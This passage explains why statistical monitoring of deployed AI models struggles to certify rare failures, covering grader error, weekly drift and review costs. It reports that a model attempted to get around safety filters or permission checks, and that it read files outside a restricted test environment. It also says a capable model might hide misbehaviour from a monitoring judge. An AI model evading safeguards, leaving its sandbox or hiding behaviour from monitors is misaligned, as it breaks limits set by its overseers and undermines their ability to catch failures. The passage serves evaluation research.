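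A certificate from live traffic can also go out of date within weeks. In data from earlier GPT-5 models, Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given misbehaviour typically varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between successive models, partly because the system's instructions changed.

In large evaluations, grader errors can matter more than sampling error. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (2026) replayed 150,454 real inputs through a system with safety filters and measured harmful responses at 0.0785%, or about 118 cases. If the grader made no errors, the 95% upper bound is 0.091%, just low enough to certify a failure rate below one in 1,000. If the grader caught only 80% of harmful responses, the bound rises to 0.114%, which is too high to certify that rate. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 1,300, nearly all 118 cases could be false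 alarms. The researchers could not check either possibility because privacy and legal rules prevented people from reading the responses.

The same problem appears in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), which measures how often users abuse chatbots. Automated detectors flagged 3.00% of user messages for abuse. Correcting for wrong flags lowers the estimate to 0.90%, with an interval from 0.82% to 0.99%, but doesn't add abuse that the detectors missed. The sample was large enough to measure the share of messages flagged by any detector to within about 0.04 percentage points, so more messages would have improved the estimate very little.

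A judge that flags 1% of harmless conversations would produce about 100,000 false alarms in ten million conversations. Checking them at one minute each would take people nearly 1,700 hours.

Anthropic also monitors its own staff's use of its models. For Fable 5.1, it found attempts to get around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and some rarer behaviours in fewer than 0.001%. If the outputs were independent draws, it would take about 474,000 of them, with one observed case, to show at 95% confidence that a behaviour occurs in fewer than 0.001%. Each further case would raise the number required. The monitoring found no deliberate underperformance on tests and no long-term deception, but a capable model might also hide these behaviours from a judge. Anthropic says that some behaviours are so rare that no feasible number of investigations could describe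 them well, and calls this an inherent limitation of behavioural testing.

Stored results can contain failures that nobody has noticed. An outside partner testing Fable 5.1 found that the model had read files outside the test's restricted environment in one of thousands of trials. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing in the same evaluation.
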